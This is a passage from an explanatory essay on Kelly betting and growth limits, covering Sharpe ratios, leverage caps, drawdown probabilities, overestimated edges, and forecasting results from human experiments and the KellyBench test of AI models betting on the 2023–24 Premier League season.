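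This limit is often unclear. The conventional limit for detailed weather forecasts is about two weeks, but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports starting conditions from which a machine-learning model reproduced past weather with some skill for at least 33 days. This shows that such starting conditions exist, but not that forecasters can find them before the weather happens.

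*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to the pinball argument, accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. At least in betting, the limit is less severe than it looks, because a predictor can choose its events and only has to be more accurate than the price. One that was right 75% of the time at even money would need about 106 bets to reach a trillion dollars, instead of the 20 a perfect predictor would need. If randomness were the only obstacle, that would still take under four months at one bet a day.

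The supply of bets is a tighter constraint. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models by having them bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, which had 120 matchdays. With one even-money bet per matchday, a forecaster who is right 55% of the time would typically end such a season 82% richer. But the odds in the test include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, which raises the break-even probability on an even-money bet to about 52.65%. This removes roughly half of the forecaster's five-point advantage and, because growth is roughly proportional to the square of the advantage, more than three-quarters of the growth. The typical gain falls to about 14%.

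Even with a thousand even-money bets that all settle on the same day, a perfect predictor can only double its money that day. How fast its money grows depends on how quickly bets settle and free the money for the next one. Twenty doublings would take 20 years if each contract took a year to settle.

The predictor also needs others to bet against it. In the last of the 20 bets, it stakes $524 billion, and others must stake the same amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues model a market in which bettors only win money from one another, so no bettor can end up with more than the total they all brought. A predictor that starts with a thousandth of the money can multiply its wealth at most a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, however well it forecasts. The price in this model is the average of the bettors' probabilities weighted by their wealth, so as the predictor gains wealth, the price moves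 toward its forecast.

In a real order book, a large order reaches this limit much earlier, because it uses up the cheapest offers first and each further contract costs more. Gu and colleagues subtract this extra cost, the liquidity loss, from what an accurate forecast would otherwise earn.

The other bettors may also become suspicious. Kelly's gambler could still bet at the original odds after receiving the result over the wire, so the bookmakers must either not know about the wire or not react to it. As Beygelzimer and colleagues note, a rational bettor facing other rational bettors should in theory not bet at all, since the price already reflects at least as much information as the bettor has. People trade anyway because they disagree about who is right, but they would have little reason to disagree with a predictor publicly known to have won every bet.

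## The growth limit set by return and variance in financial markets

A forecaster who runs out of people to bet against can look for a larger market. Thorp gave up sports betting after his successful test, partly because it required carrying cash between casinos in Nevada and partly because his Wall Street operations paid better. Financial markets can absorb far more money than bookmakers can. But share prices can move by any amount, so the rule for bets that simply win or lose needs extending.

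### From stakes to leverage

Suppose an asset has an expected return of m a year and a volatility, or standard deviation of returns, of s. An investor puts a share f of their wealth into it and keeps the rest in Treasury bills, which pay the risk-free rate r. Unlike a stake on a coin, f can exceed 1 if the investor borrows. At f = 2, or leverage of 2, the investor has borrowed an amount equal to their wealth and holds twice their wealth in the asset.

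To find the growth rate, Thorp cuts the year into n short steps. In each step the asset returns m/n plus or minus s/√n, with equal chances, which gives the right mean and variance over the whole year. The investor's return in one step is

R = r/n + f[(m − r)/n ± s/√n]

When R is small, ln(1 + R) is close to R − R²/2. The average of R is [r + f(m − r)]/n. The average of R² is f²s²/n, plus terms that become negligible as the steps get shorter. Adding up the n steps gives the growth rate per year:

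g(f) = r + f(m − r) − f²s²/2

The extra return rises in proportion to leverage, but the growth lost to fluctuation rises with its square. The slope of the curve is m − r − fs², which is zero at

f* = (m − r)/s²

This is the Kelly fraction for an asset whose price moves continuously. Putting it back into the formula gives the highest possible growth rate:

g(f*) = r + (m − r)²/(2s²) = r + S²/2

Here S = (m − r)/s is the Sharpe ratio, the yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation.

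The curve is an exact parabola, so growth falls back to r at twice the Kelly fraction. Brockwell shows in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* that real prices fit this curve well. He simulated an investor who held an index fund of 500 large American companies from 2002 to early 2023, after tax and with interest-free borrowing. The shares had an expected return of 8.2% and a volatility of 20%, so the Kelly fraction was about 2. The investor's wealth grew at 0.062 a year without borrowing, 0.083 with leverage of 2, and 0.063 with leverage of 3.

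### Sharpe ratios and doubling times

For a given risk-free rate, the growth limit depends only on the Sharpe ratio. A low-volatility asset and a high-volatility one with the same ratio have the same limit, because the investor can use more leverage on the low-volatility asset. The table leaves out r and shows only the growth from the S²/2 term.

| Sharpe ratio | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Time until a full Kelly investor is 98% likely to be ahead |
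|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 5.5 years | 64 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4 months | 4 years |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8 weeks | 21 months |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1 month | 1 year |

The times in the last column come from a formula of Thorp's, and they are long because full Kelly is so volatile. At the Kelly fraction, the yearly standard deviation of log wealth equals the Sharpe ratio, S. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, log wealth rises by an average of 0.5 a year, with a standard deviation of 1.

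The time needed to reach a distant goal is uncertain for the same reason. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) gives a formula for its spread. For a full Kelly investor aiming to multiply their money a thousandfold, the standard deviation is about 54% of the average time, whatever the Sharpe ratio. At S = 2, the average is about three and a half years and the standard deviation is nearly two years.

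Real portfolios have had Sharpe ratios from roughly 0.4 to 2.7. American shares had a ratio of about 0.41 in Brockwell's data. Adding long-term Treasury bonds, which tended to rise when shares fell, increased it to 0.59. Thorp assumed a 20% return and 15% volatility for Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, and a 6% risk-free rate, which gives a ratio of 0.93. Thorp's own funds compounded at about 20% a year with 6% volatility for more than 28 years, which gives about 2.3 with the same risk-free rate. Brockwell estimates a ratio of 2.72 for Renaissance's Medallion fund, based on its yearly returns before fees between 1988 and 2018.

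Medallion's wealth grew at 0.49 a year, doubling about every 17 months. A Sharpe ratio of 2.72 would in theory allow 3.7 a year, or a doubling every ten weeks. Brockwell estimates that the fund was using about 7% of the Kelly leverage. Large funds today also grow at rates that a full Kelly investor could match without an exceptional Sharpe ratio. Citadel's main fund gained 15.3% in the first ten months of 2026, according to *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026). That is a growth rate of about 0.17 a year, which requires a Sharpe ratio below 0.6 at full Kelly.

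### Where a high Sharpe ratio comes from

In 1989 Richard Grinold published what he called the fundamental law of active management, which links the Sharpe ratio to forecasting skill:

S ≈ c√N

Here c is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and N is the number of independent bets in a year. (Strictly, the law concerns the information ratio, which measures returns against a benchmark such as a share index. When the benchmark is cash, the two ratios are the same.)

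To see why it holds, suppose we measure each forecast and outcome in standard deviations from its average and make each bet proportional to its forecast. The profit on a bet is then the forecast times the outcome, which has an average of c and a standard deviation close to 1 when c is small. Over N independent bets, the total profit has an average of cN and a standard deviation of about √N, so the ratio of the two is about c√N.

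Polakow and Gebbie (2018), in *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?*, give the example of an investor who is right 60% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. One bet a year gives a ratio of 0.2, five give 0.45 and twenty give 0.9. At the same correlation, reaching a ratio of 2 takes 100 bets a year. Reaching 2 takes 1,600 bets a year with a correlation of 0.05, and 40,000 with a correlation of 0.01.

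The law is consistent with Kelly's result that mutual information limits growth. If a signal and an outcome are both normally distributed with correlation c, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − c²), or about c²/2 when c is small. N independent signals a year therefore carry Nc²/2 of information. Since S = c√N, this equals S²/2, the growth limit derived from return and variance. The approximation also works for the 60% coin, where c²/2 is 0.02 and the growth rate per toss at full Kelly was 0.0201.

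In theory, then, very weak forecasts can produce enormous growth if there are enough of them. In *Towards Financial World Modeling*, Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues (2026) trained AI models on second-by-second US share prices and trading data. Their best model's forecasts of returns over the next 15 minutes had a rank correlation of about 0.03 with actual returns. Forecasting some 700 shares every 15 minutes would produce about 4.6 million forecasts a year. If these were all independent bets that cost nothing to place, the law would give a Sharpe ratio of about 66 and a growth limit above 2,000 a year, far beyond what any investor achieves.

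Separate bets are rarely independent. Polakow and Gebbie found that daily returns on 41 of the most heavily traded South African shares moved in no more than eight independent ways. Gold-mining shares tended to move together, as did banks. Adding government bonds raised the number to only nine, and adding 13 international assets raised it to 13. Because the growth limit is proportional to the number of independent bets, an investor who counted the 41 shares as 41 bets would overstate the limit about fivefold.

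Even a modest correlation between investments limits how much diversification can raise the Sharpe ratio. *Introduction to Risk Parity and Budgeting* (2014) considers an investor who splits money among 30 hedge funds. If the funds were independent, the Sharpe ratio would be about 5.5 times that of an average fund. With a correlation of 20% between each pair, it is only 2.1 times as high. For N funds with the same Sharpe ratio and volatility, and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the multiple is √[N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)], which cannot exceed 1/√ρ. At a correlation of 20%, this limit is 2.24, so 30 funds already provide nearly all the possible benefit.

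Skill also varies over time. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes improving on Grinold's estimate by dividing the average correlation between forecasts and outcomes by the standard deviation of that correlation from one period to the next. If skill were constant, the measured correlation would vary only by chance, by about 1/√N, and this ratio would reduce to Grinold's law. If skill varies, extra bets in the same period stop helping. Suppose an investor's monthly correlation averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The ratio is then 1 for a month and about 3.5 for a year, however many shares the investor trades. When Merchant and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and tested it in different months, the month accounted for 97% of the variation in how well it forecast returns.

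An investor can also place more bets by acting on weaker signals, but *Quant 4.0* (2023) points out that this brings in more false signals and lowers the correlation. The growth limit is proportional to Nc², so if doubling the number of bets reduces the correlation from 0.05 to 0.03, the limit falls by 28%. Moving into unfamiliar markets carries the same risk. Polakow and Gebbie see no reason to expect an analyst who understands South African industrial companies to be equally good at judging Chinese private equity.

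The growth limit also depends on how closely an investor's holdings follow their forecasts. The version of the law in the CFA Institute's course for investment professionals includes a transfer coefficient, which measures this. Rules against short selling or large positions reduce the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.5 halves the Sharpe ratio and cuts the growth limit to a quarter.

### Caps on borrowing

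Reaching the S²/2 limit can take more leverage than any lender would allow. For example, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 and a volatility of 10% returns 20% a year above the risk-free rate. Its Kelly fraction is 0.20/0.10², or 20, so the investor would have to borrow 19 times their own wealth.

| Leverage | Growth above the risk-free rate, per year | Doubling time from that growth alone | Sudden loss on the assets that leaves nothing |
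|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 3.6 years | 100% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 22 months | 50% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 9.5 months | 20% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.5 months | 10% |
| 20 (full Kelly) | 2.0 | 4 months | 5% |
| 40 | 0 | never | 2.5% |

A cap of 5 cuts growth from 2.0 to 5 × 0.20 − 25 × 0.01/2, or about 0.88. It also reduces the gain from better forecasting. Doubling the Sharpe ratio to 4 would quadruple growth without a cap, but with a cap of 5 it raises growth only from 0.88 to 1.88.

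The cap matters less for a more volatile strategy. With the same Sharpe ratio of 2 but 40% volatility, full Kelly would need leverage of exactly 5, and the investor would get the full growth rate of 2.0. An investor who cannot borrow enough therefore has a reason to prefer volatile assets.

Thorp describes a real case with very similar numbers. In 1997 Art Quaife used a little over five years of monthly returns to work out the best portfolio for a company that could choose among Berkshire Hathaway, a biotechnology share called BioTime, an index fund and Treasury bills. With unrestricted borrowing, the best portfolio had leverage of about 20 and a growth rate of 2.10 a year. Nearly two-thirds of the assets would have been in the index fund, the least volatile of the three risky choices. The company's broker allowed leverage of only 2, which reduced growth to 0.62 and removed the index fund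 from the portfolio. Without borrowing, growth was 0.36.

Thorp thought it would be foolish to use the unrestricted portfolio, partly because the returns came from a historic bull market. When Quaife used more cautious figures, growth at a leverage of 2 fell from 0.62 to 0.19.

The Kelly fraction grows without limit as volatility approaches zero, so when a trade has almost no risk, the amount an investor can borrow determines the growth rate. For example, in December 1983, during the break-up of AT&T, Thorp's partnership bought $330 million of the old company's shares and sold short $332.5 million of shares in the new AT&T and the seven regional companies being split off from it. The two sides were equivalent, so the partnership could expect to keep the difference, which was less than 1% of the position.

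Caps on leverage also make taxes more costly, because an investor already at the cap cannot borrow more to offset them. If a government taxed gains at 45% and refunded 45% of losses, it would shrink both by the same proportion. Thorp shows that an investor free to borrow could then raise leverage by a factor of 1.82 and lose only the tax on the risk-free return.

### Jumps and trading costs

The formula for g(f) assumes that prices move in tiny steps and that the investor adjusts the portfolio after each one, but in October 1987 the American share index fell 23% in a day. An investor with leverage of 2 would have lost 46% of their wealth, and their leverage would have risen to 2.85 before they could sell. Anyone with leverage above about 4.3 would have lost everything and owed money. The formula gives a Kelly fraction of 6.2 for Berkshire Hathaway, which Thorp considers inadvisable because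 of this risk.

Hsieh and Barmish's gamble with a rare 95% loss showed how far the variance formula can overstate the best stake. A much smaller jump also has a large effect on the leveraged strategy in the table. Suppose the strategy loses 10% in an instant once every 20 years, on average, and its ordinary returns rise just enough to keep the expected return unchanged. Its volatility rises only from 10% to about 10.2%, and the formula still gives leverage of 19, at which the first jump would bankrupt the investor. Including the jump in the average logarithm of wealth lowers the best leverage to about 9.5 and growth to about 1.35. Even at this lower leverage, a jump would wipe out about 95% of the investor's wealth.

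Costs reduce the return without reducing the risk. As with a bookmaker's margin, losing half of the excess return cuts the growth limit by three-quarters. Thorp assumes an 11% return on American shares, 15% volatility and a 6% risk-free rate, which gives a Kelly fraction of 2.2 and growth of 0.116. If the investor has to pay 8% interest to borrow, the Kelly fraction drops to 1.3 and growth to 0.100, only slightly more than the 0.099 from holding the shares without borrowing.

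Frequent traders pay the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell. Merchant and colleagues note that a forecast based only on past prices and volumes can contain a real signal and still be unprofitable, because the signal may be smaller than the spread. They compared 2,448 ways of turning forecasts into trades. The choice between trading at every forecast and trading once a day changed the Sharpe ratio by 2.3 when orders went through at the midpoint of the spread, and by 24.7 when traders paid the whole spread. Traders who send orders directly to the market typically pay 55% to 88% of the spread. They can pay more than the whole spread if the order is large, or if other traders acting on the same signal have already moved the price.

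## Drawdowns and overestimated edges

If prices never jump, trading is free and the investor knows the edge exactly, an investor who grows at the S²/2 limit has an even chance of losing half their starting wealth at some point. One who overestimates the edge runs a larger risk, and their wealth may not grow at all.

### The chance of losing half

Let c now stand for the stake as a multiple of the Kelly fraction, so that c = 0.5 means half Kelly. Thorp shows that in the continuous-time model, leaving interest aside, the chance that wealth ever falls to a share x of its starting level is

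x^(2/c − 1)

The 60% coin shows where the formula comes from. At the full Kelly stake of 20%, each toss multiplies wealth, W, by 1.2 or 0.8, and so multiplies 1/W by 1/1.2 or 1/0.8. On average that is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8, or exactly 1. If W starts at 1, the average of 1/W therefore stays at 1 however long the bettor plays. Now suppose the bettor stops if wealth falls to one half. In the runs that reach this point, 1/W ends at 2. In all the others, wealth eventually grows without limit and 1/W shrinks to zero. The average can only be 1 if half the runs reach the stopping point. (With real tosses the chance is somewhat lower, because wealth usually drops past one half instead of landing on it.)

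For other stakes, the average of W^(−λ) stays at 1 for some power λ, and the same argument gives a chance of x^λ. Brockwell shows that log wealth grows by an average of M = (c − c²/2)S² a year above the risk-free rate, with a variance of V = c²S². So λ is 2M/V, which simplifies to 2/c − 1.

| Stake, as a multiple of Kelly | Chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth | Chance of ever falling to a tenth | Chance of doubling before halving | Share of the highest excess growth |
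|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million | 99% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 89% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 67% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 46% | 56% | 75% |
| 2 | certain | certain | 50% | 0% |

At full Kelly, an excellent forecaster is as likely to lose half their bankroll as a mediocre one, because the Sharpe ratio cancels out of the exponent of the drawdown probability. The excellent forecaster bets more and goes through the same swings in less time.

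These chances are for falls from the starting level. An investor who keeps betting will eventually suffer a fall of any given depth from a previous peak, even at a small fraction of Kelly, because each new peak is another chance for such a fall. Smaller stakes make these falls less frequent. In the continuous model, each time an investor's highest wealth to date grows tenfold, there are on average 2.3 separate halvings from a peak at full Kelly, one at half Kelly and 0.13 at quarter Kelly.

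Very accurate forecasters can have the deepest drawdowns. Hsieh and Barmish consider a bettor who wins 99% of even-money bets and so has a Kelly fraction of 98%. Over 252 bets (a year of trading days), the bettor has a 92% chance of losing at least once, and each loss takes 98% of their wealth. Six wins in a row make the money back, so the stake still maximises growth. For Hsieh and Barmish's other gamble, with its rare 95% loss, the expected largest fall from a peak is 90% at the Kelly stake. Limiting that expected fall to 20% means staking about 10% of wealth instead of two-thirds, which cuts the growth rate from 0.040 to about 0.009.

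### What caution costs

The last column of the table is c(2 − c), the share of the highest excess growth that a bettor earns at each stake. Half Kelly keeps 75% of the growth and halves the standard deviation of log wealth. Going from half to full Kelly adds the remaining quarter, but it raises the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth from one in eight to one in two. In Thorp's experience, most gamblers and investors strongly prefer half Kelly or close to it. Renaissance's Medallion fund seems to have been far more cautious. Brockwell estimates that it used 7% of the Kelly leverage. Under the model, a fund at that level would earn about 13% of the highest excess growth, and its chance of ever losing half its starting wealth would be about five in a billion.

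An investor can also choose a fraction by penalising variance. Hakobyan and Lototsky maximise the growth rate minus γ times the variance of log wealth per bet. On a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 50%. With γ = 1 the best stake drops to about 20%, which reduces growth by 38% and variance by 86%. In the continuous model the best multiple of Kelly under this penalty is 1/(1 + 2γ), so half Kelly is optimal when γ = 0.5.

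Most people find it easier to say how large a loss they could stand. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, start from such a limit and look for the stakes that maximize the growth rate while keeping the chance of ever falling below a share α of starting wealth under β. An investor might accept a 10% chance of ever being more than 30% below starting wealth, so that α = 0.7 and β = 0.1.

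With many bets at once, that chance has no general formula, and the problem is hard to solve directly. Busseti and colleagues replace the limit with a condition that guarantees it. The average of R^(−λ) must be at most 1, where R is the factor by which one round of bets multiplies wealth and λ = ln β/ln α. As with the coin, if the average of W^(−λ) cannot rise above 1, the chance of ever falling to α cannot exceed α^λ, which equals β. The condition is also convex, meaning any blend of two acceptable sets of stakes is acceptable too. Standard software can therefore find the best stakes without getting stuck on a second-best answer.

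For α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, λ is 6.46. The same condition also limits the chance of a fall of any other size, so the chance of ever losing half is at most 0.5^6.46, or 1.1%. In the continuous model, an investor meets the condition by betting 27% of Kelly, which keeps 46% of the excess growth.

Busseti and colleagues tested the method on 19 risky bets with 100 possible joint outcomes, simulating 10,000 runs of 100 rounds. With full Kelly stakes, the growth rate was 0.062, and wealth fell more than 30% below its starting level in 40% of runs. With the constrained stakes, the growth rate was 0.043, and only 7% of runs fell that far. The guarantee was stricter than necessary, and loosening it until the simulated risk was 10% raised growth to 0.047. Ordinary fractional Kelly with the same risk grew wealth at only about 0.035, because it shrinks every bet in proportion, while the constrained method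 can also spread money over more bets. The advantage depends on the bets. In a second test, with returns more like those of shares, fractional Kelly did about as well. For a single bet that wins or loses, the constrained stake is always a fractional Kelly stake.

### Believing in too large an edge

Every figure so far assumes the bettor knows the true probabilities. A bettor who thinks the edge is twice its true size calculates a Kelly fraction twice as large as it should be, and betting that much produces no growth in wealth. The table shows what happens to someone who believes a coin lands heads 60% of the time.

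| True chance of heads | Growth per toss at full Kelly (staking 20%) | Growth per toss at half Kelly (staking 10%) | Highest possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.0204 | −0.0050 | 0 |
| 55% | −0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 0.0150 | 0.0201 |
| 65% | 0.0404 | 0.0251 | 0.0457 |

Half Kelly gives up a quarter of the growth if the bettor's estimate of the edge is right. If the true edge is half the estimate, half Kelly maximizes growth.

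Overestimating a probability by five percentage points can make a bettor lose money on a bet with a real edge. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a coin that lands tails 40% of the time. The bookmaker estimates the chance of tails at 35%, and the bettor estimates it at 45%. After the bookmaker's 5% margin, a winning $1 bet on tails returns $2.71. The bettor's real edge is about 8 cents on the dollar, but the bettor estimates it at 22 cents and stakes 13% of wealth instead of the correct Kelly stake of 5%. At 13%, wealth shrinks by about 0.3% a toss over the long run. Staking half as much would earn over 90% of the highest possible growth.

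Uncertainty about an edge doesn't by itself justify betting less. If a coin is equally likely to be a 55% coin or a 65% coin, the table gives a growth rate of −0.0001 or 0.0404 for a 20% stake. The average is 0.0201, the same as for a coin known to land heads 60% of the time. The growth rate from a given stake is linear in the probability, so only the average probability matters. Bets that settle together are an exception, since one flaw in the forecaster's model can make them all lose at once. The simulations in *Why fractional Kelly?* similarly suggested to their author that uncertainty mattered less than the author had thought. The author was only weakly convinced that systematic overestimation explains why betting less than full Kelly seems to work.

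But forecasters are likely to overestimate their edges, mainly because they bet where their forecasts differ most from the price, and a large gap can come from an error in the price or in the forecast. Suppose the differences between true probabilities and prices have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and so do the forecaster's own errors. When the forecaster gives a 50-cent contract a 56% chance, the true probability is on average only 53%. A forecaster whose errors average zero over all contracts can therefore still overestimate the probabilities of the ones they buy.

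If A is the variance of the true edges and B the variance of the forecaster's errors, the true edge on a bet averages A/(A + B) times the estimate. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the same ratio as the best fraction of Kelly to bet on a raw estimate. With equal variances the ratio is one half and full Kelly produces no growth, which agrees with the earlier result that a forecaster as far from the truth as the price cannot grow their wealth. If the forecaster's typical error is twice the market's, the ratio is one-fifth, and a full Kelly bettor stakes five times the best amount.

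Searching through many strategies makes the bias worse. Over one year, a worthless strategy has a measured Sharpe ratio of zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. A researcher who tests 1,000 independent worthless strategies on a year of data should therefore expect the best to show a ratio of about 3.2. Thorp lists such data mining among the reasons estimated stock returns tend to be too high. He adds that successful strategies attract other people's money, and that rules on taxes, commissions and borrowing change. Even in blackjack, where a player can calculate the odds, the real edge is smaller than the theoretical one because of fatigue, imperfect shuffling and cheating.

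Some overestimation arises without selection. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite work by Han, Yu and Mathew showing that when log returns are normally distributed, an investor who puts estimated returns and variances into the Kelly formula stakes too much on average. The formula divides by the variance, so underestimating the variance raises the stake more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

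### Shrinking the estimate

The usual remedy is to move the estimate part of the way toward the price or, for an investment, toward the risk-free return. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that, for bets, this is equivalent to staking a fraction of the Kelly amount. The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* uses the 2020 US presidential election as an example. Betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance, and the forecasting site 538 gave him about 90%. Someone who fully trusted the 90% would have staked 75% of their wealth, and someone who gave the model and the market equal weight would have staked half as much. If the true chance was midway between the two, at 75%, repeatedly making bets like the larger one would have shrunk the bettor's wealth by about 4% per bet.

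*The Axiomatic Trader* warns against combining a reduced edge estimate with half Kelly. Suppose halving the estimated edge is the right correction. A bettor who does that and then bets half Kelly stakes a quarter of the original amount, which is half the best stake. This is safer but gives up a quarter of the available growth. A bettor may still want the smaller stake for protection against drawdowns.

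The right amount of shrinkage depends on how accurate the forecaster and the market are, so bettors have to estimate it from past results. Uhrín and colleagues compared betting strategies on horse racing, basketball and soccer, and found that an adaptive form of fractional Kelly suited a wide range of settings. They also found that a worse forecasting model can easily make more money than a better one if its staking strategy is better.

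*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) proposes a different remedy for investors who misjudge how far a share price will move. In its model, investors can hold a bond and a share that rises or falls by a fixed factor each period. In one simulation, the share gains 50% or loses a third with equal probability, but the investor believes it will triple or lose two-thirds. The investor therefore puts 46% of their wealth into the share instead of 20%, and earns less than the bond pays.

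Lillo and colleagues add put options, which pay out when the share price falls below a set level. If the investor's estimates are right, options add nothing, because a mix of the share and the bond can reproduce their payoff. If the estimates are wrong, some portfolios with options do better than plain Kelly when the real moves are larger than expected, and others do better when the moves are smaller. The investor cannot know in advance which kind to hold, so Lillo and colleagues split the money between one of each. The faster-growing portfolio eventually makes up nearly all the wealth, so the combination grows at the same long-run rate as that portfolio. With an even split, the investor always has at least half the wealth that the better portfolio alone would have produced.

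In the simulations, the combination matched the better portfolio over 300 periods, but not over five. The proof covers only this simple market. The gains also depend on option prices that reflect the investor's own mistaken estimate of volatility, so an investor who is wrong when option traders are right could not count on them.

### How long an edge takes to confirm

An investor could avoid the problem by measuring the edge before betting heavily on it. A Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T. For a true ratio of S to stand two standard errors above zero, the investor therefore needs about

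T = (2/S)² years

That is 16 years for a ratio of 0.5, four years for 1, one year for 2 and three months for 4. For even-money bets, confirming an edge takes about 100 bets on a 60% coin, 400 on a 55% coin and 10,000 on a 51% coin. Thorp's own record implies a ratio of 2.3. Over 28.5 years and about 1.25 million bets, that is about 12 standard errors above zero, which rules out luck as an explanation.

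A result two standard errors above zero shows that an edge probably exists, but gives only a rough estimate of its size. An investor who measures a ratio of 2 over one year has an estimate of 2 ± 1. If the true ratio is 1, full Kelly on the estimate is twice Kelly and wealth doesn't grow. To guard against this, the estimate has to be two standard errors above half its own value, which takes four times as long as getting it two standard errors above zero, or 16 years at a ratio of 1 and one year at 4. A full Kelly investor is 98% likely to be ahead after the same time, because they end up ahead exactly when the strategy's realised ratio is more than half the one they assumed.

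An investor who stays out of the market until the edge is two standard errors above zero waits (2/S)² years, where S is the Sharpe ratio. Over that time, a full Kelly investor's log wealth grows by (2/S)² × S²/2 = 2, whatever the value of S. The investor who waits therefore misses a 7.4-fold gain, or just under three doublings, which is a modest delay for someone who hopes for 20 doublings.

The calculation assumes that the edge stays the same while the investor measures it. An edge with a ratio of 1 that competitors discover within two years will disappear before anyone can confirm it. A record may also leave out rare disasters. The strategy described earlier, in which a sudden 10% loss about once every 20 years could bankrupt a leveraged investor, has an 82% chance of going four years without such a loss.

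### A well-calibrated predictor

A superior predictor can overestimate its edges even if it is well calibrated, meaning that events it puts at 60% happen 60% of the time. Suppose it gives 60% to two equally large groups of events. Contracts on the first group cost 50 cents, and 55% of those events happen. Contracts on the second cost 70 cents, and 65% happen. Overall, 60% of the events happen, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But in each group the actual frequency is halfway between the forecast and the price, so the predictor's full Kelly stakes are twice what they should be and its wealth does not grow.

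To avoid this, the predictor has to treat the price as evidence, so that its final probabilities are right on average at every price. It then doesn't need to shrink its estimates further, and choosing the bets with the widest gaps does no harm.

Greater accuracy also reduces the growth lost to overestimated edges. If the predictor's typical error is half the market's, the best fraction of Kelly is 80%. A predictor that ignored the price and bet full Kelly would still get about 94% of the growth available at that fraction. Overestimated edges are therefore mostly a problem for forecasters who are about as accurate as the market or worse. The predictor still has to find out how its accuracy compares with the market's. It can do this faster than an investor with a single strategy, because it can forecast thousands of events without betting on them. But such a test doesn't show whether other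 traders would have taken the opposite side at the market price, or whether those who did would have known something the predictor didn't.

Calibration does not protect against drawdowns. On the way from $1 million to $1 trillion, a predictor with exactly correct probabilities would see its wealth halve from a peak about 14 times on average at full Kelly, and about six times at half Kelly. At quarter Kelly it would average fewer than one halving, but its wealth would grow only 44% as fast as at full Kelly.

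## What people and AI systems have earned from better forecasts

Many people bet badly even when they know the true probabilities. In *Rational Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave $25 each to 61 students and young professionals with quantitative training. The players bet on a coin for half an hour, long enough for about 300 tosses. They knew that it landed heads 60% of the time, and they could keep up to $250 of their winnings.

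Staking 20% of their money on heads every time would have given players about a 94% chance of reaching the cap, but only 21% reached it, and 28% lost everything. The average payout was $91. Eighteen players staked all their money on a single toss, and about two-thirds bet on tails at some point. The players didn't have to forecast anything, so their poor results came from how they bet.

In a later experiment, the players had to forecast as well as bet. In *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), Haghani and James White gave 118 young adults trained in finance an early look at the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*, with share and bond prices blacked out. Each player started with $50 and could trade an American share index and 30-year Treasury bonds on 15 different days, with up to 50 times leverage. They picked the right direction in only 51.5% of about 2,000 trades.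 They finished with $51.62 on average, and one in six went bust.

At even money, a 51.5% chance of winning allows a growth rate of only 0.00045 per bet, so good sizing could have kept these players from going bust but could not have made them rich. Five experienced traders also played, and all made money, with a median gain of 60%. They were right 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily when the news was clear. For comparison, a full Kelly bettor with a 63% chance of winning would typically double their money in 20 even-money bets.

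Thorp and the horse-racing bettor Bill Benter both forecast and sized their bets well over many years. Grady and colleagues describe how Benter bet on races in Hong Kong. His computer model estimated each horse's chances, which he combined with the probabilities implied by the public odds. Where the combined estimates still differed from the odds, he bet a fraction of the Kelly stake, and he reduced his stakes further because his own bets moved the odds. *Bloomberg Businessweek*'s 2018 profile of Benter put his winnings at close to a billion dollars.

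### KellyBench

KellyBench, the football-betting test by Grady and colleagues, gives AI models much the same job. Each model replays the 2023–24 Premier League season one matchday at a time. It has match records going back to 1993, player statistics and past odds, and it writes its own forecasting software. It can bet on the result of each match and on whether there will be more than 2.5 goals. After each matchday it receives the results and can revise its methods. It must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

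Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. The results are from April 2026 and cover models released around the start of that year. Developers have since released stronger ones.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss compared with the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8% | +34% | −33% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | +22% | −45% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −52% | −14% | −100% | +0.054 |
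| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66% | +34% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −90% | −78% | −100% | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost the whole bankroll. The last column shows that the basic problem was forecasting. Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. On the bets they placed, all five models' forecasts were worse than the odds.

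By the relative-entropy formula, the difference in log loss is also the growth a full Kelly bettor would lose per bet if the bookmaker took no margin. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets per season on average, so betting full Kelly on its forecasts would have lost it roughly 84% of its money, even at fair odds. It lost only 8% because it bet much less. In one run it concluded that it had no edge and placed penny bets for the rest of the season.

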